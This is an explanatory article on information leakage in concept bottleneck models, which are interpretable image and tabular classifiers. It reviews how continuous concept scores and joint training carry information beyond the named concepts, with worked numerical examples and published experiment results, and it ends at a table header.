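# Information leakage in concept bottleneck models: how continuous concept scores carry unlabelled information

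## Concept bottleneck models and the meaning of leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a machine-learning model that first scores an input on a list of concepts that people have named in advance, then computes its answer from those scores alone. A CBM for identifying birds might score a photograph on attributes such as "has black wings" or "has a hooked beak" and predict the species from the scores. This design lets a person read and correct the scores, which is hardly possible with the inner activations of an ordinary neural network. Information leakage occurs when the scores hold information beyond the concepts they are named after. For example, the score for "has black wings" might be slightly higher for crows than for blackbirds, and the second step could use that difference to separate the two species even though both have black wings.

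### Two parts and two promises

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave the design its modern form. They trace the idea to systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals. Neural networks trained directly on the answer later became more accurate than those systems. Their method turns almost any such network into a concept bottleneck model by resizing one layer to one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the true value of its concept.

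The part of the network up to that layer is the concept encoder, g. It maps an input x to a list of concept scores, ĉ = g(x). The rest is the label predictor, f, which maps the scores to a predicted task label, ŷ = f(ĉ). Since the whole model is f(g(x)), the input can affect the prediction only through the scores. Training requires examples with both a task label y and concept labels c, the annotated true values of the concepts, usually 0 or 1. Once trained, the model needs only x.

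The standard test dataset is CUB (Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011), which has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Crowdworkers without birding expertise marked each image for 312 yes-or-no attributes, and they often disagreed, for example on whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species share. Many later studies of leakage reuse this version, in which all birds of a species have the same concept labels, whatever each photograph shows.

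A CBM is meant to explain its predictions through concepts and let people intervene on those concepts. On CUB, the label predictor is a single linear layer, so its weights show which attributes count for or against each species. In an intervention, someone replaces a predicted concept score with another value, usually the true one, and the label predictor recomputes its output. A birdwatcher who can see that the wings are brown can therefore improve the model's guess without knowing the species. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on a second task, grading the severity of knee arthritis on x-rays from 0 to 3 using ten clinical concepts such as bone spurs. Supplying the true values of two concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that an intervention can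 also serve as a hint, letting an expert pass on knowledge that would be hard to express by editing pixels.

Both promises rely on the assumption that a score represents only its concept. How safe that assumption is depends first on what kind of number the score is.

### Hard, soft and logit scores

A hard score is 0 or 1, while a soft score is a probability between 0 and 1. A logit is an unbounded number, which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a probability. Suppose two photographs get logits of 2 and 4 for "has black wings". Their soft scores are about 0.88 and 0.98, but with a cut-off at 0.5, both hard scores are 1. The label predictor can use this difference between the photographs only if it receives the soft scores or logits.

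Logits also make interventions awkward, because no finite logit corresponds to a probability of exactly 1. Koh and colleagues worked around this by setting the logit to the 95th percentile of its training values when the concept is present, and to the 5th when it is absent.

### Three training schemes

Training adjusts g and f to minimise a loss, a number that grows with the model's errors. Write L_c for the loss on the concepts, added up over all of them, and L_y for the loss on the task label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining them, where Σ adds up the training examples:

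| Scheme | Loss for the concept encoder g | Loss for the label predictor f |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Σ L_c(g(x), c) | Σ L_y(f(c), y) |
| Sequential | Σ L_c(g(x), c) | Σ L_y(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | Σ [L_y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_c(g(x), c)] | the same sum, minimised together with g |

In independent training, the label predictor learns from true concept labels and receives the encoder's scores only at test time. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of an encoder that has already been trained. Joint training trains both parts together, so errors on the task label also change the encoder, and the weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to task accuracy. Joint training approaches ordinary training without concept labels as λ approaches zero, and sequential training as λ approaches infinity.

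On CUB, the joint model (λ = 0.01) misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.0% for the independent model, 24.3% for the sequential model and 17.5% for an ordinary network. The joint model's concept scores were only slightly more accurate than those of the other two concept models, with an average error of 3.1% against 3.4%. More accurate concepts therefore seem unlikely to explain the whole gain, which Koh and colleagues attribute to the joint model being able to modify the concepts to improve task performance.

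That freedom could make interventions, which replace the predicted scores with true concept values, less effective. On the x-rays, where they normally set λ to 1, they also trained a joint model with λ at 0.01, and interventions made its grades slightly worse. Giving the joint bird model's label predictor probabilities instead of logits raised its error to 22.4% but made interventions work better.

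### Entropy and mutual information

To say precisely what a score contains beyond its concept, researchers use two quantities from information theory. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. For a variable whose outcomes have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over the outcomes, in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess, and its entropy is only about 0.47 bits. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats, and 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.)

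Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

Here H(A|B) is the average uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Suppose a friend watches a fair coin land and reports the result. The report carries 1 bit about the coin if the friend is always right, and none if the friend answers at random. If the friend is wrong one time in ten, whichever way the coin landed, the listener is left as uncertain as about the biased coin above, so the report carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. The conditional form, I(A;B|D), measures how much information B adds about A when D is already known.

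### Incomplete concept sets

Let X, C and Y stand for the input, the concept labels and the task label as random variables. A concept set is incomplete if

I(Y;X|C) > 0

In words, someone who knows every concept label could still predict the task label better by looking at the input. In an invented example with four equally common species, A and B have black wings, C and D do not, and any clear photograph identifies the species. Identifying the species takes 2 bits. If "has black wings" is the only concept, its label supplies 1 bit and the photograph supplies the other.

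Espinosa Zarlenga argues that incomplete concept sets are normal outside the laboratory, since annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept that a future task will need. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as tumour grade, when the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. In CUB, by contrast, the majority vote gives each species one fixed list of attributes, so the labels determine the species wherever no two lists are the same. To make the set incomplete, Espinosa Zarlenga had to keep only 22 of the concepts.

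One remedy is a side channel, a group of extra activations that the label predictor can also use but that are not tied to any named concept. Koh and colleagues considered this but noted that a person who corrects a concept can then no longer be sure of having corrected all the information the model has about it. Without a side channel, the missing information can reach the label predictor only through the concept scores.

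### Leakage and its two kinds

Information leakage is information in the concept representation beyond what the concept labels themselves contain. For example, wing colour is informative about species, so a wing-colour score that carries no more information about species than the wing-colour label does is not leaking.

Parisini and colleagues distinguish two types of leakage by what the extra information is about. In task leakage, a concept's score carries more information about the task label than the true concept label does. In interconcept leakage, it carries more information about other concepts than the true label does. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applies their two leakage scores and describes both as zero for a model whose concept predictions add no information to the concept values.

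The four invented species can show both kinds of leakage at once. Suppose the soft score for "has black wings" is always 0.95 for species A, 0.80 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.05 for D. Every score is correct when rounded to 0 or 1, but the unrounded score identifies the species, so it carries 2 bits about the species while the label carries 1. The extra bit is task leakage. Suppose a second concept, "has a red belly", is true of A and C only. There is then interconcept leakage too, because the wing score determines belly colour even though wing colour doesn't help predict it among these birds.

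Adding the second concept makes the set in this example complete, but the wing score still leaks. An incomplete set makes leaked information more useful to the label predictor, but leakage can occur without one. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, are therefore a little imprecise in writing that leakage arises when the concepts do not fully determine the task label. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a joint model on a complete set of three statistically independent concepts. Each score still predicted the other two concepts better than chance, with an AUC above 0.6 (guessing gives 0.5, perfect prediction 1).

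Almudévar and colleagues give a more general diagnosis that covers both situations. Training requires each concept to be recoverable from its own part of the representation but does not limit what else that part contains. In the extreme case, a representation could encode the entire input and still meet this requirement.

The first clear reports of leakage date from 2021. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) went back to the knee x-rays and trained CBMs with a single concept each. They compared each model with a predictor that received the true value of the same concept. A model that passed on only the concept should have done no better than this predictor. Across the ten concepts, the joint models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, while the predictor had errors between 0.59 and 0.80. The errors of independent and sequential models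 were much closer to the predictor's, so Margeloiu and colleagues attributed the leakage to joint training.

Mahinpei and colleagues then showed that leakage does not require joint training. They trained an encoder to recognise handwritten fours and fives, using images that included neither digit, and only afterwards trained a label predictor to tell odd digits from even ones using the encoder's two scores. The true concept labels were all 0, so they were useless for the task, yet the predictor reached 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Researchers disagree about whether this sort of leakage is always harmful, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some leakage to be accurate.

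### Concept errors and misplaced evidence

A concept error is a wrong score, such as 0.1 for "has black wings" on a crow. Errors usually remove information. If a score carries less information about the species than the true concept label would, Parisini and colleagues classify the shortfall as poor concept learning. Leakage can occur even when every score falls on the correct side of the cut-off, as in the four-species example, so concept accuracy is a poor guide to it. Parisini and colleagues compared two models with essentially the same concept accuracy and found that, in one of them, each concept's scores also tracked the task label and the other concept.

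An encoder can also get a concept score right by using the wrong part of the image. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) use "locality" for the desired behaviour, in which a concept's score depends only on the region that shows the concept. They blacked out parts of the CUB photographs and recorded how far the concept scores moved. Covering the relevant body part and covering an unrelated one had nearly the same effect, differing by only 4.7%. In one example the model still gave the colour of a masked tail, presumably from the colour of the head or body. Margeloiu and colleagues had seen something similar in saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output. The map for wing pattern covered the whole bird in both independent and joint models, though they cautioned that saliency methods may be ill-suited to CBMs.

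Raman and colleagues stress that locality and leakage are different, although one of their own metrics is confusingly named "locality leakage". Either can occur without the other. A tail-colour score that an encoder computes only from the head leaks nothing if it always equals the true label. A wing score that depends only on wing pixels can still leak if it varies with a feather detail that separates one black-winged species from another.

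The causes also differ, and the data contributes a good deal to poor locality. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) reports that CBMs can learn to use the right regions when the link between image and concept is clear, for instance because concepts do not always occur together. CUB's species-level labels make this harder because they pair the same tail colour with the same head colour in every photograph of a species. An encoder that infers one colour from the other therefore receives little or no penalty in training.

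## How a concept score records distance as well as presence

Mahinpei and colleagues showed with handwritten digits that leakage occurs even when the encoder is trained without any information about the task. This happens because a soft score or a logit varies with the input's distance from the boundary between "concept present" and "concept absent", and that distance can help with tasks that were unanticipated when the encoder was trained.

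### One score, one direction

Suppose a model has one input feature, a number x, and the concept is "x is greater than 0". Suppose also that training on the concept labels alone has produced the score σ(2x), which is above 0.5 exactly when x is positive, so its concept accuracy is 100%. The task, chosen afterwards, is to predict whether x is greater than 1. The inputs 0.5 and 2 have different task labels but the same concept label, 1, so a predictor that receives only the concept label cannot distinguish them. Their scores are different, at 0.73 and 0.98. The score at x = 1 is about 0.88, so a label predictor that uses the score at that point as its threshold classifies every input correctly.

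We can measure the leak in bits. Suppose x is equally likely to fall anywhere between −2 and 2. A quarter of the inputs then have the task label "yes", so the task label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. A concept label of 0 determines the task label, while a concept label of 1 leaves "yes" and "no" equally likely, so the concept label supplies 0.31 bits on average. The score supplies all 0.81 bits. The extra 0.5 bits are task leakage, even though producing the score used no task labels.

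With several input features, the simplest encoder computes a logit z = w·x + b, where w is a vector of weights, one per feature, and b is a constant. The boundary is the set of points where z = 0. An input's signed distance from the boundary is z/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w and the sign shows which side the input is on. The logit is therefore this distance times a constant. The score changes when an input moves directly towards or away from the boundary but not when it moves parallel to it, so a single score records position along one direction only. If the task depended only on position along a direction parallel to the boundary, and the data showed no correlation between that position and distance from the boundary, the score would not help with the task.

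In a deeper network, the last layer applies the same formula to the previous layer's activations. The distance is then measured in the space of those activations, which may distort the original input space considerably.

Mahinpei and colleagues call this encoding of the data unavoidable, which is true of the networks people train, but the concept loss does not require it. The usual losses are smallest when the score equals the true probability that the concept is present. In the illustration, that probability jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, and a score that jumped with it would leak nothing. A sigmoid with finite weights can only approach such a step. Even the steeper score σ(20x) gives 0.99995 for x = 0.5 and a value even closer to 1 for x = 2, so the scores still preserve the order of the inputs. When the input leaves the concept uncertain, as a blurred photograph does, intermediate scores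 are correct and further training will not remove them.

### Uninformative and empty concepts

Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, built small datasets that isolate the effect. In the one they call Blobs, each point has two features and comes from one of four normally distributed clusters:

| Cluster centre | Concept label | Task label |
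|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

The concept label does not help predict the task label, because each concept value occurs equally often with both task labels. The concept is still easy to learn, because a straight line separates the two upper clusters from the two lower ones. The layout is symmetrical about the horizontal axis, so that axis is the natural boundary, and a point's second coordinate is its signed distance from it. A score that rises with this distance orders the clusters by their second coordinates, −2, −1, 1 and 2, and so keeps all four distinct.

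Lockhart and colleagues trained an encoder with one hidden layer of 128 units on the concept labels. Their label predictor was a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each point the majority task label among the three training points with the most similar scores. This classifier has no weights to train, so information in the scores could not be missed through a second network failing to converge. Over 20 runs, it averaged 85.6% accuracy with soft scores and 49.5% with hard ones. Accuracy with soft scores ranged from 64.2% to 96.2%.

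The task labels alternate 0, 1, 0, 1 as the score increases, so separating them takes three cuts. A linear predictor that receives one score can make only one cut, so it classifies at most three of the four clusters correctly. Simple predictors, which people often choose because their weights are readable, can therefore limit how much leaked information is usable, but 75% accuracy is still well above chance.

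In a second, more extreme dataset, NoConceptBlobs, every point has the concept label 0, as if no training photograph showed the concept. The encoder learns a boundary beyond all the points, so every point gets a low score, but points nearer the boundary score slightly higher. Accuracy on the task was 98.1% with soft scores and 47.4% with hard scores, which were all 0.

In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit test, the labels for the concepts "is 4" and "is 5" were just as uninformative, yet the soft scores for these concepts predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 69% accuracy. The test used equal numbers of odd and even digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The encoder and label predictor were networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each.

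Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, helped trace the source of the extra information. An image's position along the first of these directions was enough to predict whether its digit was odd or even with 86% accuracy. That position had a correlation of −0.72 with the "is 4" score and −0.67 with the "is 5" score, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Both scores therefore roughly measured position along a direction that happens to separate odd digits from even ones.

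Lockhart and colleagues repeated the test with their nearest-neighbour classifier. They say they removed threes and fours instead, and they obtained 67.3% accuracy with soft scores and 50.5% with hard ones. When they put the missing digits back, soft scores reached 64.2% and hard scores 59.6%. If all ten digits are about equally common, a classifier that identified every three and four and guessed the parity of the rest would be right about 60% of the time. Including examples of both concepts in the data therefore reduced the leakage considerably but did not eliminate it.

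### Is it only a problem of unfamiliar inputs?

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, instead explain leakage as a case of domain shift, in which a model meets inputs unlike any in its training data and has no means of recognising them as unfamiliar. In their version of the digit test, the encoder trained only on fours and fives, and a linear classifier then learned to predict parity from the encoder's scores for the other eight digits. They measure leakage as twice the difference between the classifier's accuracy and 50%. An ordinary CBM leaked about 28% on this scale, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%.

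Their own model, GlanceNet, does have such a means. It checks how well it can reconstruct an image and how close the image's representation is to those of the training classes, and it answers at random if either check fails. It rejected about 85% of the test images, and leakage was about 2%, compared with about 30% without the rejection step. Much of this reduction comes from the random answers. Guessing on 85% of the images would reduce leakage from 30% to about 4.5% even if the remaining images leaked as much as before.

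Another test used images of simple shapes. The encoder learned shape, size and rotation from pictures in which the shape hardly moved, and the later task was to tell where the shape was. The ordinary CBM's scores for these three concepts leaked 80% on the same scale, equivalent to 90% accuracy, even though none of the concepts describes position.

Domain shift cannot explain every case of leakage, though rejecting unfamiliar inputs is still sensible. In Mahinpei and colleagues' digit test, neither the training images nor the test images contained fours or fives. In Blobs, all the points come from the same four clusters, and both values of the concept are well represented. Leakage occurs in both tests, even though a rejection step would reject few inputs in either.

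An intermediate score can also reflect legitimate doubt about the concept. In Lockhart and colleagues' OverlappingBlobs dataset, the clusters for the two concept values overlap, so no encoder can determine the concept for some points. These points all have task label 0, so doubt about the concept is evidence about the task. Soft scores gave 99.7% accuracy and hard scores 51.9%. Lockhart and colleagues propose using Monte Carlo dropout to keep this kind of information while removing the rest. Under the definition used here, both kinds count as leakage because the concept label contains neither.

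### Several scores, several directions

Each additional concept can add a direction in which the scores record distance. For example, suppose points have two features, x and y, and the concepts are "x is greater than 0" and "y is greater than 0". The two labels show only which quarter of the plane a point lies in, but two linear logits give its exact position. In general, if a linear encoder has boundaries in at least as many independent directions as there are input features, anyone who knows its weights can work out the whole input from its logits. Hard scores don't allow this, because k of them can take at most 2ᵏ combinations of values.

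Mahinpei and colleagues showed something close to this with a two-feature task. Their data fell into three mutually exclusive concepts with 300 points each, and the boundary between the two task labels cut across the concepts. About 60% of the points had the positive task label. Networks with three hidden layers of 32 units learned the task from four different inputs:

| Input to the network | Task accuracy |
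|---|---|
| True concept labels | 74.5% |
| Scores from an encoder with sigmoid outputs | 89.5% |
| Scores from an encoder with linear outputs | 95.9% |
| The two original features | 99.3% |

A network given the true concept labels could do no better than answer "yes" for two of the concepts and "no" for the third. A network given the linear scores was over 20 percentage points more accurate, although the encoder that produced them picked the right concept only 87.0% of the time. Because exactly one concept is true of each point, only two of the three scores varied independently, and the original data also had two features. When Mahinpei and colleagues plotted the scores in two dimensions, they found the original points and task boundary only mildly distorted, so the bottleneck had kept nearly all the information. They warn against taking the small drop in accuracy from 99.3% to 95.9% as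 evidence that the concepts explain the task, since it mostly reflects how little the encoder changed the data.

### Why a sigmoid hides information without removing it

The lower accuracy with sigmoid outputs may look like evidence that a sigmoid removes some of the leaked information. Mathematically it removes none. The sigmoid is invertible, meaning that each probability s comes from exactly one logit, z = ln(s/(1 − s)), so a probability and its logit have the same mutual information with any other variable. (Computers do lose some through rounding. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, every logit above about 17 becomes a probability of exactly 1.)

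The sigmoid changes the spacing between values. Its slope is s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at a logit of 0 and about 0.018 at a logit of 4. If the task in the illustration with the score σ(2x) becomes "x is greater than 2.5", the inputs 2 and 3 need different answers. Their logits are 4 and 6, but their probabilities are 0.982 and 0.998, a difference of about 0.016. To move its output from −2 to 2 between these inputs, a linear label predictor needs a weight of 2 if it receives the logit and about 258 if it receives the probability. Gradient-based training takes longer to reach such a large weight, and the penalty on weights in many training schemes works against it. With several scores, a straight task boundary among the logits also becomes a curved one among the probabilities.

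Mahinpei and colleagues attribute the drop from 95.9% to 89.5% to the sigmoid, which they say severely deformed the task boundary and made it harder to learn. A label predictor's accuracy therefore shows how much leaked information that predictor used, which may be less than the scores contain. Lockhart and colleagues' nearest-neighbour classifier partly avoids this problem because squeezing a single score hardly changes which points are each other's neighbours.

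### Concepts with no meaning at all

The concepts "is 4" and "is 5" are at least related to whether a digit is odd or even. To see whether such a relationship matters, Mahinpei and colleagues replaced meaningful concepts with random ones. They took 500 images each of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and the task was again to tell odd from even. For each concept, they gave each of the 784 pixels a random weight between 0 and 1 and added up the weighted pixel values. The concept was true of an image if this sum fell below a random cut-off drawn from the range of sums in the training images. Each concept is therefore true of the images on one side of a random hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in 784-dimensional space.

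They trained an encoder to predict these labels and then a label predictor on its soft scores. For comparison, they trained another label predictor on the hard version of the same concepts. The results are averages over ten runs:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft scores | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.76% | 59.16% | 3.4 |
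| 2 | 65.31% | 71.57% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 72.19% | 80.62% | 8.4 |
| 10 | 73.29% | 82.69% | 9.4 |
| 50 | 78.18% | 89.68% | 11.5 |
| 100 | 78.27% | 92.39% | 14.1 |

A network that received all the pixels reached 99%. Increasing the number of concepts from 50 to 100 added almost nothing to the hard result but nearly three points to the soft one. This would be expected if each new soft score records position as well as a yes or no. Even the hard concepts became more useful as their number grew, which matters for attempts to stop leakage by making activations binary.

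These random concepts are slightly relevant to the task. Every weight is positive, so each sum grows with the amount of ink in the image, and ones and sevens usually contain less ink than zeros and sixes. Some of the hard accuracy therefore comes from a real connection between ink and parity. Positive weights also make the hyperplanes more alike. Two of these weight vectors typically meet at an angle of about 41 degrees, compared with nearly 90 if the weights could have either sign, so each new concept adds less new information. Neither point undermines the comparison between the two columns, because both use the same concepts.

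*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) also reports that the dimensionality of the features and concepts significantly affected leakage in synthetic experiments.

### Sequential training is no guarantee

Some researchers still believe that separate training solves the problem, despite these experiments. For example, in *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) rank concepts by how informative they are, so that a model can work with only the first few. To check that leakage did not explain their accuracy on the CUB birds, they trained the encoder first and called this a "zero-leakage protocol". The model still identified 72.09% of the birds from 16 concepts. Sequential training stops task errors from altering the encoder, but the scores can still record distance, so the test cannot rule out leakage. *Uncertainty-Aware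 Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) makes the weaker, more defensible claim that sequential training mitigates leakage.

The experiments by Mahinpei and Lockhart are convincing because the soft scores gave higher accuracy than any predictor could achieve from the true labels. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses this comparison to define leakage as the amount by which a model's task accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor given the true concepts. Such a surplus is strong evidence of leakage, but its absence doesn't rule leakage out. On CUB, the true labels together identify nearly every species, which leaves almost no room for a surplus. An encoder's mistakes about concepts can also lower accuracy by more than leakage raises it.

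Sequential models do not always leak as much as joint ones. They showed much less leakage in Margeloiu and colleagues' x-ray test, although Parisini and colleagues cite Mahinpei and colleagues for the view that the two leak about equally. Parisini and colleagues extend the point about leakage to concept models built without concept labels, which often use CLIP, a network that represents images and text in the same space. These models score a concept by projecting the image's representation onto that of the concept's description. Such a score is a position along a direction, so the distance argument applies to it directly, although Parisini and colleagues did not measure how much these models leak.

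Their measurements of jointly trained models are consistent with this. Raising λ, which brings joint training closer to sequential training, reduced leakage, but only to a minimum above zero. This minimum was higher for models that use logits than for models that use probabilities. A sigmoid cannot change mutual information, so the difference must come from what the models' encoders learned or from errors in estimating the information.

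## How training adds information to the scores

The distance effect occurs even without task labels. Joint training adds a second source of leakage, because the encoder can learn to shift its scores in ways that help the label predictor, as long as the shifts raise the concept loss only slightly.

### Fur, tails and a cheap signal

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives the example of a model that tells cats from dogs. Both animals have fur and a tail, so the true labels of these two concepts don't help with the task. A jointly trained encoder can still score "fur" slightly higher than "tail" for cats and slightly lower for dogs. The label predictor can then tell the animals apart by comparing the two scores.

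Training favours scores that carry class information because encoding it barely raises the concept loss. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, a concept that is present adds −ln s nats, where s is its score. If cats and dogs all have fur and a tail, and every animal scores 0.90 for both, the concept loss per animal is −2 ln 0.90 = 0.2107. If cats instead get 0.92 for fur and 0.88 for tail, and dogs the reverse, the loss is −ln 0.92 − ln 0.88 = 0.2112. The increase is only about 0.0005 nats because the lower loss on one concept almost offsets the higher loss on the other. Concept accuracy stays the same, since both scores remain well above 0.5.

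The signal can reduce the task loss by far more than it increases the concept loss. Without the signal, the label predictor's best option for two equally common animals is to give each a probability of 0.5, for a task loss of ln 2 = 0.693 nats. With the signal, it can identify every animal, and the task loss can fall almost to zero. Getting that close to zero takes large weights because the two scores differ by only 0.04. A linear label predictor needs a weight of about 115 on the difference to give the correct animal a probability of 0.99. But even a weight of 10 reduces the task loss by 0.18 nats, more than 300 times the increase in concept loss.

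A shift of size d adds −ln(1 − d²/0.81), or roughly d²/0.81, to the concept loss, so a shift a tenth as large adds about a hundredth as much. Joint training multiplies the concept loss by λ. With a large λ, a shift of 0.02 can raise the total loss while a shift of 0.002 still lowers it, provided the label predictor's weights grow to match. A larger λ therefore shrinks the signal but doesn't necessarily remove it. If training also penalises large weights, a large enough λ can remove the signal altogether, because no combination of shift and weight then lowers the total loss.

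The figure of 0.0005 assumes that both concepts are present in every picture, in which case the encoder could also lower the concept loss by raising both scores towards 1. If fur and tails are instead each visible in 90% of the pictures of each animal, the best possible score is 0.90, and the same shift raises the concept loss by about 0.0045 nats. This increase is nine times as large but still tiny compared with 0.693, and it still falls with roughly the square of the shift.

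### The pull on a single score

The same incentive appears in the steps by which training adjusts a model. As a further illustration, take a yes-or-no task and a linear label predictor that receives logits. It gives concept i the weight w_i and predicts "yes" with probability p. To lower the joint loss, gradient descent pushes the logit of concept i in proportion to

(y − p) w_i + λ (c_i − ĉ_i)

where y is the task label, c_i the concept label and ĉ_i the score as a probability. The λ term pulls the score towards the concept label. The other term contains the task label but not the concept label. If w_i is positive, it raises the score whenever the task label is 1 and lowers it whenever the task label is 0, whether or not the concept is present.

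Suppose the concept is absent, its weight is 2, and the label predictor gives a probability of 0.9 to the correct task label, 1. The two terms balance when the score is 2 × 0.1/λ, which is 0.2 for λ = 1 and 0.02 for λ = 10. When the task label is 0, both terms push the score towards 0. Among examples without the concept, a higher score is therefore a sign that the task label is 1. A real encoder cannot set each score separately because all its outputs share weights, but the two terms still push it in these directions.

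The task term is large relative to the concept term when λ is small. It is also large when p stays far from y, which happens if the concepts leave out something the task needs or if the label predictor is too simple to use them properly. It never reaches zero, because a finite logit cannot give a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so even a complete concept set leaves some incentive to add information to the scores.

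If the label predictor receives probabilities instead of logits, the task term is also multiplied by the slope of the sigmoid, which is only about 0.01 for a score of 0.99.

Parisini and colleagues (*Journal of Machine Learning Research*, 2026) tested four causes of leakage that correspond to these conditions: weak concept supervision, over-expressive scores, an incomplete concept set and a label predictor too simple for the task. They used three synthetic datasets and two real ones. Of the synthetic datasets, TabularToy consists of tables of numbers, while dSprites and 3dshapes consist of images of simple shapes. The real datasets were CUB and HAM10K. HAM10K contains skin-lesion images with 18 concepts, and the task is to tell malignant lesions from benign ones. The researchers measured task leakage and interconcept leakage separately, and counted one set of models as leakier than another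 if both measures were clearly higher, or if one was clearly higher and the other about equal.

### Weak concept supervision

Parisini and colleagues found that leakage falls as λ rises. In one small example, the task label was 1 if either of two concepts was present. At a very low λ of 0.01, the scores for the first concept were distributed more like the task label than like the concept itself.

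Margeloiu and colleagues trained x-ray models on a single concept, and the results show how much information a jointly trained encoder can put into one score. With joint training, the one-concept models had errors of at most 0.50, not far above the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. Sequential training also gave an error of 0.42 with all ten concepts, but its one-concept models had errors between 0.56 and 0.76.

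Havasi and colleagues varied λ on CUB and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict an early warning score from 0 to 15, which alerts staff to abnormal vital signs, using 22 concepts such as "severe fever". Their concept accuracy counts an example as correct only if every concept is right at once:

| λ in joint training | Hospital: all concepts right | Hospital: warning score right | CUB: all concepts right | CUB: species right |
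|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |

On the bird photographs, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by seven points without lowering concept accuracy, as one would expect if the scores can carry extra information with little change to the concept predictions. Reducing λ further sharply lowered concept accuracy and did not improve species accuracy. Concept accuracy here counts a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts are right, so an encoder that got 3% of its concepts wrong at random would score only about 3%. In the hospital records, weakening the concept supervision by lowering λ made the concepts less accurate without improving the warning score.

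Havasi and colleagues regard both concept sets as complete, so missing concepts cannot explain the gain on the birds. They point to encoders that predict each concept separately and so cannot express relationships between concepts, such as fur and scales excluding each other. A label predictor that receives soft scores can learn these relationships. Parisini and colleagues see a similar benefit in interconcept leakage. If one concept's score is poor, the label predictor can use traces of that concept in the other scores to recover it.

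The effect of a given λ depends on the sizes of the two losses, so the same value can have different effects in different studies. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) continually rescales the concept loss during joint training to keep it comparable with the classification loss.

### Scores with more room than the labels need

Parisini and colleagues call continuous scores over-expressive for yes-or-no concepts and argue that a model will generally use the extra capacity to store information about the task. In their experiments, models with logits and models with probabilities leaked about equally at low λ. The models with logits responded less to a rise in λ and had a higher minimum leakage.

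The sigmoid's slope is a likely explanation. The slope is near zero when a score is close to 0 or 1, so little of the task loss's gradient reaches the logit if the label predictor receives probabilities. If it receives logits, the gradient reaches them in full. The concept loss also does little to limit changes in this region. For a concept that is present, moving the logit from 6 to 8 changes the concept loss by only 0.002 nats, but it changes the input to a label predictor that receives logits by 2. When λ is very small, the concept loss hardly constrains either kind of model, which would explain why both then leak so much.

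Parisini and colleagues consider logits suitable for concepts that are themselves continuous, because the score then has no more capacity than it needs to represent the label. Models that represent each concept by a vector have even more capacity than those that use logits.

### A missing concept

Mahinpei and colleagues built a task in which the effect of removing a concept is easy to calculate. Each data point has three coordinates, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Each of the three concepts is whether one of the coordinates is positive, and the task label is 1 if at least two of them are. The model receives seven features computed from the coordinates. Six are each coordinate plus its sine and each coordinate plus its cosine, and the seventh is the sum of the squared coordinates. There were 2,000 training points and 1,000 test points.

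Suppose the model has only the first two concepts. If both coordinates are positive, the task label is 1, and if both are negative, it is 0. In the remaining half of cases the third coordinate decides, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Someone who knows the two true labels can therefore reach an accuracy of at most 75% and an AUC of at most 0.875. A network trained on the true labels reached exactly these figures. (Mahinpei and colleagues put the maximum accuracy at about 83%, which is a slip.)

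A jointly trained model with scores for the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Its accuracy was above 90% at every λ they tried up to 0.1, while at large λ it dropped well below that of an ordinary network. To find out where the extra information was, they measured how well each of the first two scores predicted each concept at λ = 0.1:

| Model | AUC for the score's own concept | AUC for the other of the first two concepts | AUC for the third concept |
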